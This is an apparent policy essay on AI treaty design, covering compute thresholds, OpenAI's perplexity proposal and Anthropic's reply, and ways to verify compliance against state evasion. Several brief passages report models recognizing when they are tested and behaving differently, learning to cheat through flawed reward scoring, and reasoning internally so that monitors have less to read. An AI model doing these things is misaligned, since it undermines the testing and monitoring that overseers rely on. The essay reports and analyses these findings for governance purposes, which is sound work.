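The talks about testing models before release could soon raise the question, because the negotiators will have to decide which models to test. American states already use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Under a federal executive order of June 2026, however, security agencies use a secret benchmark of skill at cyberattacks to identify the models that need review, Asia Society explains. Washington could propose a FLOP threshold to Beijing without revealing any secrets, which it could hardly do with the federal definition.

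## Is the size of a training run the right thing to agree on?

American and Chinese negotiators could write down a FLOP threshold in an afternoon. Whether it would catch the dangerous models depends on a pattern that ten OpenAI researchers described in January 2020. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and seven colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text. Loss fell steadily as training compute grew:

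loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation therefore cut the loss by about 11%. Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, and in December 2026 Kaplan and McCandlish published some of the best evidence so far that the size of a training run has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

### The case for size, and the early doubts

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the case for size. The developer knows a run's size in advance, and outsiders can check it from the number of chips and the length of the run. A high threshold also leaves nearly everyone alone, since a run of 10^26 FLOP costs over $100 million.

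California's legislators wanted similar qualities. When the state reviews which developers its AI law covers, it must consider whether they can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The size of a training run does well on all three.

But Heim and Koessler did not think that the size of a training run measured the model's danger. Like the advocates of common safety standards, they wanted a threshold only as a first filter, and would have used other evidence to decide what precautions each model needed. If a harmless model exceeded the threshold, a filter would require some paperwork from its developer, whereas a cap would forbid the model.

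Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, was more skeptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relation between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that small new models often beat large old ones. Epoch AI has since published scores that support her. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Falcon-180B, a large open model from September 2023, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scores 111. Meta's Llama 3-8B came out seven months later, took about a fifth as much compute, and scores 117. The margins of error are wide, but the smaller model was probably at least as good.

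A single compute threshold doesn't suit every kind of model. The 2023 US executive order set a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

### Better algorithms and a shrinking threshold

The most predictable problem is that algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which makes training nearly three times as efficient each year. The true halving time could be anywhere from five to 14 months.

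Suppose that efficiency triples every year. After *t* years, a run of a given size does the work of one 3^*t* times larger. A run of 10^24 FLOP matches today's run of 10^25 when:

3^*t* = 10, so *t* = ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

With Ho and colleagues' range, the same tenfold erosion would take between 17 months and almost four years. A government would have to lower the cap at the same rate to keep forbidding the same capability. The table starts from MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP and uses the earlier assumptions about the H100, with a rent of $2 an hour.

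| Years after the start | Cap that forbids the same capability | Cost of renting the chips | Time on one machine with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | $1.1 million | 8 years |
| 2.1 | 10^23 FLOP | $110,000 | 9.5 months |
| 4.2 | 10^22 FLOP | $11,000 | 4 weeks |
| 6.3 | 10^21 FLOP | $1,100 | 3 days |

By the last row, the cap would affect people who do not think of themselves as AI developers. A hospital that adapted a model with 70 billion parameters to its own records, using 3 billion tokens of text, would need about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP and would break the law. A good gaming graphics card could reach the cap in about four months. If the point at which MIRI's draft requires approval fell by the same factor, from 10^22 to 10^19 FLOP, a student with a single H100 would need an inspector's permission for an afternoon's training run. MIRI considers most ordinary processors and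 graphics cards too weak to need monitoring for now, but accepts that states will have to revise the threshold for monitoring as algorithms improve. This is why its draft also restricts research on algorithms.

The table may overstate the gains for small runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. If so, a low cap on run size would lose its effect more slowly than a high one.

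At the frontier, however, efficiency now seems to matter more than size. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had become the main source of growth in capability. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of his figures by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, he also thinks that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. This may already have happened, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than that.

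A threshold could instead rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning, who forecast how many models the EU's threshold would cover, also tried a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which is manageable for regulators. But under this rule, the company that uses the most compute sets the threshold for everyone. With the record at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule would miss an equally capable model that a more efficient company trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

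### Capability from outside the main run

Developers also make a model more capable after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that from April 2024 the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. The change came roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The timing doesn't prove that these methods caused the speedup, but comparing individual models also suggests that they help. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, scores 139 on the index, the same as xAI's Grok 3, which took at least 25 times as much compute.

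A law can count training done after pretraining toward its compute threshold. California's already includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting one large run into several stages. But this doesn't account for the fact that a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add much more capability than a FLOP of pretraining.

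Computation at inference is harder to include because it takes place after the training run has ended. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were relying on pretraining scale just as companies turned to inference for further gains. On many benchmarks, using 100 times more computation per question raises a model's score from about 20% to 80%, though some models level off earlier. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. An answer 100 times longer takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP, which is one fifty-millionth of a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Longer answers would be expensive for a company with a billion users, but not for a government that wanted a few thousand excellent answers about cyberattacks. A cap on training therefore restrains mass-market products more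 than it restrains a small group with one important task.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek showed how little compute this can take when it released R1 in January 2025. It trained a Chinese open model with 32 billion parameters on some 800,000 examples, many of them written by R1. The smaller model then solved 73% of the problems on an American mathematics contest, against 47% for a version trained with reinforcement learning instead. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of what the MIRI draft allows without approval. However, the underlying model had already taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so distillation passed on reasoning skill with much less compute than it would have needed to pass on everything else.

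In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. A treaty could add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total. But the internet is full of text written by AI models, so a strict version of this rule would add the compute of several frontier models to almost every new model's total. The EU's AI Act instead counts the compute used to generate training data. For R1's examples, that would add only about 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

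AI that improves AI research could speed up all of these changes. An essay with evidence from inside Anthropic, reposted by 53AI, describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce published research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test 15 months later. If such systems raised the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to tenfold, a model that once needed a training run at the threshold could be trained with a tenth of the compute after one year instead of two. With a thirtyfold yearly gain, that would take eight months, which is less time than most parliaments need to amend a law.

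This research still needs chips. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because companies use so much of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating data. His evidence is therefore much stronger against limiting single training runs than against limiting a developer's total compute.

### Limits on capability or on the developer

The obvious alternative is to limit what a model can do. A capability threshold might forbid a developer to continue once a model can break into a well-defended network unaided, however many FLOP were used to train it. Better algorithms and distillation don't weaken such a rule, and it still allows small, harmless models.

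But nobody can test a model until it has been trained, and the tests are imprecise. On Epoch AI's index, the best estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is just under 150 and for GPT-5.1 just over it, but the error range of each runs from below 149 to at least 152. An agreement that set the limit at 150 would permit Claude Opus 4.5 and ban GPT-5.1 over a difference that is within the margin of error.

Progress is making the measurement problem worse, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and may behave differently. Rival governments would also be reluctant to share a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, because the test is itself a guide to what such help looks like.

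Other rules are based on the developer's revenue or spending. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A Michigan bill would set no compute threshold and would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending is easy to audit, and a spending threshold exempts hobbyists. Revenue is a weaker test, since Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build safe superintelligence, raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Both measures would work badly between the United States and China, because wages and electricity prices differ and a state laboratory with free chips might report almost no spending.

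In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest instead restricting the total compute a company uses to improve AI capabilities, excluding most work on safety and on serving customers. This would cover experiments and reinforcement learning as well as the final training run, and it takes account of Kaplan's point that research needs chips. The work would be hard to sort, because companies would have an incentive to describe experiments as safety research. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss capabilities work. That might be tolerable between allies, but between rivals each classification would require someone to look at what the other side's researchers were doing.

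### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure somewhere between size and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which depends on how much probability a model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

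perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as size. It is also a single number that can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, and it doesn't max out as benchmarks do.

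OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, where models began to solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI's newest internal model is at 0.732. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next set of new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, possibly as soon as 2027. His essay also proposed the kind of shared limits that Altman and Brockman endorsed eight days later. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that his essay did not name a first limit either.

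Kaplan answered on December 4 with Anthropic's own losses, and compared both companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
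| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses can't be compared because each company uses its own test text. Within each company, the table supports Kaplan's first objection, that pretraining loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in capability. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's review of the proposal, finds a similar gap over a longer period. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the company may have changed how it splits text into tokens during that time.

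His next objection is that developers could deliberately worsen the score without making the final product worse, by changing how they end pretraining or adding a second training goal. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost almost nothing. By contrast, to get a poor capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, a combination he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of automated training tasks, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to cheat. As evidence he gives misbehavior scores for four recent Claude models, which fall from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2 (lower is better).

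That is weak evidence for a large claim. The scores cover four models from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to realize it was being tested. Better pretraining could also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that better pretraining would also improve the models used as monitors.

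The first two objections are much stronger, and Anthropic has no obvious interest in making them. The capability limit that Kaplan prefers would bind Anthropic before OpenAI, at least on these scores. However, he tested Claude in its best internal settings and OpenAI's models only as released to the public. He would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that independent auditors working inside each company would check these measures.

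Perplexity would also be harder to use in a treaty than between two American companies. Washington and Beijing would need a test text that no developer had trained on, such as news articles published after training had ended. They could measure prediction error per character so that different ways of splitting text did not matter. Each would also depend on the other to test its real model and not a weaker copy. A FLOP count has the advantage that the computation leaves traces in chips and electricity use.

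### What evidence would settle it

Governments could find out fairly cheaply whether larger training runs still produce more dangerous models. They could compare models of different sizes that one developer trained at about the same time with similar methods, so that the algorithms are nearly the same. Anthropic's four recent models are such a family, and other companies have their own. Each company could give evaluators the total FLOP for every model, including later training, and let them test how much each one helps with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. A compute threshold would be worth having if the dangerous abilities appeared only in the largest models, provided someone revised it every year, but not if a model with a tenth of the compute had most of those abilities.

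The tests should also measure what a model is inclined to do. If Kaplan's misbehavior scores hold up, the larger models were more capable but better behaved, so size might track a model's capabilities but not its likely behavior.

A second measurement is how long small models take to catch up with large ones. If efficiency triples every year, it will be 6.3 years before a run of 10^24 FLOP can match one of 10^27, which would give governments time to prepare. If evaluators found small models passing the same dangerous tests after 18 months, the total efficiency gain, including distillation, would be a hundredfold a year, too fast for any cap on single runs to keep up with.

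Whether size is the right measure would matter less for advance notice than for a ban. A notice rule set at 10^25 FLOP would bother few people, and each government would still learn whom to ask about capability, even if size were only a rough guide. A cap has to classify correctly the models just below it as well as those above, and the figures from December 2026 suggest that a cap at 10^26 would already misclassify some of them.

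## Could compliance be checked?

Under any agreement, each government will want to know whether the other is complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into two tasks, checking that declared computing was used as stated and checking that no computing is undeclared. With declared computing, a developer might describe a training run falsely, or honestly describe a run that breaks the rules. A government might run undeclared work on chips that inspectors already know about, or in a data center they don't know exists.

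A cheat needs only one gap, so a system of checks is about as good as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues looked at work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, so their methods suit a threshold of 10^25 FLOP or more much better than the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. In principle each could cover all four parts of the problem.

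| Layer | How it works | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Security functions built into AI chips record what the chips ran | No, current chips are too easy to hack |
| Network taps | Separate devices read the data that passes between chips | No, the best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and inspectors re-run samples of it | No, several technical problems are unsolved |
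| Whistleblower programs | Staff can safely report violations, perhaps for a reward | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Yes |
| Intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Yes, governments already do this |

Chip features could give the fullest record. A function called secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. But the same chip does the work and reports on it, and a company from the rival country may have designed it. The United States would have to trust chips from Huawei, and China would have to trust chips from Nvidia. Such features also have a poor security record. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in a chip after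 it leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid some of this because they are separate devices, which both governments could take apart and inspect. Technicians could also add some of them to existing data centers. However, they are less precise, and a tap is useless if the data is encrypted and nobody shares the key.

The three layers that depend on people need little new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, any of whom might talk. But a government could give secret work to a small, carefully watched group, which could be smaller still if AI did much of the engineering.

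Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, and much depends on whether they are. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%

Whistleblower programs, interviews and human spies all fail if the staff are loyal or frightened enough, so their combined chance of detecting a violation could be much closer to 50%. It would be better to pair one of them with a technical method, since a government that tampered with sensors would need engineers, who might also talk.

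### Checking a declared run

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector who stands next to a computer learns almost nothing about what it is computing. The most direct remedy is to repeat some of the training. During a training run, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals. Inspectors later pick some intervals at random, start from the saved weights, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether they get the next saved weights.

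Inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of the computation. If the developer had faked 1% of the intervals between saved points, the chance of missing all the fakes in *n* random checks would be 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at about 300 checks. For a run saved at 100,000 points, that means repeating 0.3% of the computation.

Repeating a computation rarely gives exactly the same results, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. A check must therefore tolerate small differences, which a cheat could exploit. A cheat could also design data that makes a fake interval of training look real. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a prototype by Roy Rinberg of Harvard that deals with the matching problem for inference. The workshop still listed extending such assurance to training, including proof of how much computation a run used,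 as future research.

Re-running can confirm that a declared run took place, but the same building may have hosted another run. To check, inspectors could estimate the total work from the site's power use and compare it with the declared total. Suppose a data center has 100,000 H100s and the estimate is accurate to within 10%. The margin of error would equal the work of 10,000 chips, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days on the assumptions used earlier. Forty runs at the MIRI cap would fit within that margin, but a single run of 10^26 FLOP would be more than twice as large as the margin.

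*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more exact record. A device captures all data entering or leaving the data center and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the data changes. The inspecting side needs to keep only the fingerprints and their times. If it asks about an hour, the developer must show that the declared work accounts for the traffic that produced that hour's fingerprint. The two governments would not need a processor that both trust.

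The method covers only data centers that inspectors know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for a similar system, does not address undeclared sites either. It says that someone would first have to track the chips, which it describes as mostly a political problem.

### Openness and secrecy

As in 1946, inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is a main reason arms control is so rare. The conflict is sharper for AI in one way, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself, while an inspector who sees a missile doesn't gain the missile.

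Baker and colleagues suggest a guarded computer room whose security the two countries share. The inspecting country supplies and operates the chips inside. The inspected country controls the doors and cables, so it can bring in its model weights and data and let out only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". Neither country has to trust the other's equipment, but each would have to trust its own ability to find a hidden transmitter.

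Cryptography may eventually do some of this checking without the room. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. According to the AViD report, producing such a proof has taken many orders of magnitude more computing than the computation itself, though researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years. Confidential Computing, which encrypts work inside a chip and lets the chip attest to what it ran, is much faster. But it isn't generally practical yet for training or running the largest models, and it offers limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip, which a party cheating on a treaty would have in its own building.

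The idea appeals to people in both the United States and China. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, presents such techniques as a way for the two countries to check each other without giving up secrets. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without exposing weights or data. It can do this for small computations, but nobody has yet done it for a frontier training run.

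On November 24, 2026, twelve researchers from China and Western countries published the paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which proposes turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. It names three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The names suggest supervision by people, technical proof of a claim, and equipment built into the computing system, though real schemes would mix them. For example, re-running part of a training run yields evidence about a claim but also needs trusted machines and someone to supervise them.

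The paper commits neither government to anything, and it says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. Its main value may lie in who wrote it, because if American and Chinese engineers develop a device together, neither government has to accept the other's design on trust. The paper therefore discusses how to do research that both sides would believe.

### Pilots so far

Demonstrations so far have been small. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools, on a pilot that used confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing sensitive information. The pilot addresses whether a declared model has the required properties.

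The startup Lucid Computing is going further by inviting attacks. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with 16 H100s in all, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is supposed to establish where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The institute's team will try to defeat it by faking power readings, hiding network traffic and opening the hardware. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. The targets include estimating computation from power use to within 10%, which is the basis for the figure given above for the 100,000-chip site.

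The project runs for 18 months and has not reported results. Lucid says that the system is not fit for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to expand it from two servers to 100,000 chips. The system also can't monitor chips that lack its equipment. The engineering firm Amodo is building a companion pilot with network taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

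Much basic engineering remains to be done. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya asks, for example, whether light signals split off from a data center's optical fibers would need amplifying, and whether factories could make enough taps in time. Cankaya recommends limiting the first demonstration to inference. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic about the overall task, concluding that governments could check compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. That seems plausible for declared sites, where the open questions are mostly about engineering and money. Demand is also growing. IFP notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international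 coordination.

### Runs split over many small clusters

Undeclared computing is harder to rule out. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because a single one can do little. The two weeks it needs to reach 10^22 FLOP, mentioned earlier, come from this sum:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 5 × 10^14) = 1.25 million seconds

The ban applies at 10^24 FLOP, which would take 100 times as much computation to reach. After those four years, the model would be out of date and the chips nearly worn out.

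But an evader with 100 such clusters could in theory do the same work in two weeks. Engineers used to consider this impractical because chips normally exchange results after every step of training, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, each cluster instead works on its own share of the data for a while before exchanging updates with the others. For a model with ten billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, a full update is 20 gigabytes and takes about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second. That is too slow to do after every step, but practical a few times a day. The clusters learn less efficiently this way, but even if half their work were wasted, 100 of them could exceed the cap in a month.

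The draft already prohibited this, since it treated chips networked for a joint task as one cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the rule was hard to enforce. If inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny any link to the others.

In April 2026 MIRI therefore added a limit on memory. A cluster now needs monitoring if it has more computing power than 16 H100s or more than their 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory. Memory matters because a cluster has to hold the model it is training and a good deal of temporary data. Nvidia's older A100 can have as much memory as an H100 but has only about a third of its speed. An evader could put 50 A100s, with 4,000 gigabytes between them, at one site under the original rule, but only 16 under the new one. In MIRI's simulations of networks of such sites, the change nearly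 doubled the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and required five times as many sites.

MIRI expects that an evader would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that somebody would almost certainly reveal the operation. This argument is persuasive for a frontier-scale run, but less so for an evader who only wants to pass 10^24 FLOP. That evader could use 100 clusters of H100s, each within the memory limit, and a few dozen trusted people could maintain them.

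Inspectors could also visit places at random. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States could hide a 16-chip cluster. It calculates that if 130 of them did, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would find at least one with 95% probability. The total number of inspections, *n*, follows from the chance of missing them all:

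(1 − 130/235,000)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 5,400

At just under 3,000 a year, this takes nearly two years. A network of 130 clusters with 16 H100s each would pass 10^24 FLOP in 11 days if it wasted no computing power, and in less than four months at a tenth of that efficiency. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take at least three years. Random visits would therefore probably expose the network before it finished the larger run, but long after it had broken MIRI's cap.

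### How large a hidden data center could be

An evader could also put many chips in one disguised building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how easily outsiders would notice sites of different sizes. The table adds how much computation each site could do at the speed assumed for the H100.

| H100s | Power | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year | What an outsider might notice |
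|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Large cooling plant, usually visible to satellites unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | Difficult to hide, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule it out |

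The main clue is cooling, because a site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or chillers that look too big for a building of only 2,000 square meters. The equipment at a site a tenth that size looks ordinary. The figure of 10,000 comes from one open study, in which a program that examined satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but nobody was trying to hide the data centers in the study.

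A government trying to hide a large training cluster could put the chips underground, or inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. It could also avoid the power grid. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, but Western intelligence agencies knew about it before Iran declared it in 2009. Construction on that scale needs many workers and suppliers, so spies may learn of it even when satellite images show nothing.

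Outsiders miss a lot even when no one is deceiving them. Epoch AI told 404 Media that its search of public sources may miss many American data centers below 100 megawatts, which together could provide significant computing power (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). Even a complete map of data centers would not show who uses each one.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as a threshold falls. They list four proposed bans on training, one starting at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Within a year, the smallest site in the table could exceed the 10^24 threshold, but only the largest could exceed 10^27.

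### Chips and uranium

Advocates of an AI treaty often propose tracking chips as inspectors track uranium, and new chips are probably easier to track. More than a dozen countries mine uranium, whereas advanced AI chips depend on TSMC, ASML and the three companies that make their high-speed memory. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data center. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a few plants.

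The chips needed for frontier training are also bulky. A bomb's worth of plutonium weighs 8 kg and would fit in a coat pocket, while the 26,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP weigh over 400 tonnes in their servers and draw about 30 megawatts. This advantage for verification disappears at low thresholds, since 16 H100s fit in a van and use about as much power as three home electric-car chargers.

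Nuclear material is easier to detect than chips because it is radioactive. Detectors at a border can pick up plutonium, and inspectors who wipe a surface may find particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone. Chips leave no such trace. If an evader removed the servers the night before an inspection, the inspectors would find only an empty room and its cooling equipment.

Old chips are the larger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

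For nuclear inspectors, a 5% gap in the accounts would be alarming, and for AI it could be too. If those million chips performed like H100s and one government secretly controlled them all, they could do this much work in 90 days:

10^6 × 5 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 4 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about four times the largest known training run. But many of them probably belong to small companies with no interest in breaking a treaty, and collecting them would attract attention, so the figure is a high upper limit on what an evader could hide.

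AI chips often fail or become uneconomic within several years, whereas plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands. If governments tracked all new chips, a hidden stock would therefore shrink, though better algorithms would get more out of the chips that remained. Starting to track chips early matters more than tracking them perfectly, because each quarter's sales add to the untracked chips that someone will later have to find.

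### Lessons from biological and chemical weapons

Two treaties provide evidence of what happens when inspection is weak, and when it is strong but countries are afraid to use it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

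The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly expanded its program, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the next year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. The first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain only in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

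This should lower expectations of whistleblowers and intelligence, the layers that could start soonest. American officials' suspicions were correct, but they could not prove them for more than a decade, even though far more people knew the secret than work on any AI model. Their successors might do better in a country where researchers travel, change employers and talk to foreign colleagues, but worse if AI reduced a secret project's staff to a few dozen.

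Negotiators began trying to add inspections to the convention in 1995. The United States rejected their draft in 2001 because it thought inspections would expose commercial and defense secrets without catching a determined cheat. Small laboratories with many peaceful uses are hard to inspect in any field, so limits on AI research would face the same objection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, grouped by whether they target secret projects, risky organizations, declared chips or the spread of the technology. It ranks them partly by how much they would intrude on privacy.

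The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors. They confirmed the destruction of all the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared, and they regularly visit ordinary chemical plants. Software on their instruments can be set to report only chemicals on the treaty's lists, so a company need not reveal what else it makes. The guarded computer room proposed for AI would apply the same idea to models.

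Verification worked less well for undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stock it had declared, but investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017. In principle, the convention has a strong tool for such cases. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The MIRI draft is much weaker on this point because its council must consent before an inspection can take place.

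No government has requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, which makes the accuser look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The suspect then looks innocent, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. It may also demand an inspection in return. When Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the inspectorate to confirm the poison's identity, but not to search Russian sites.

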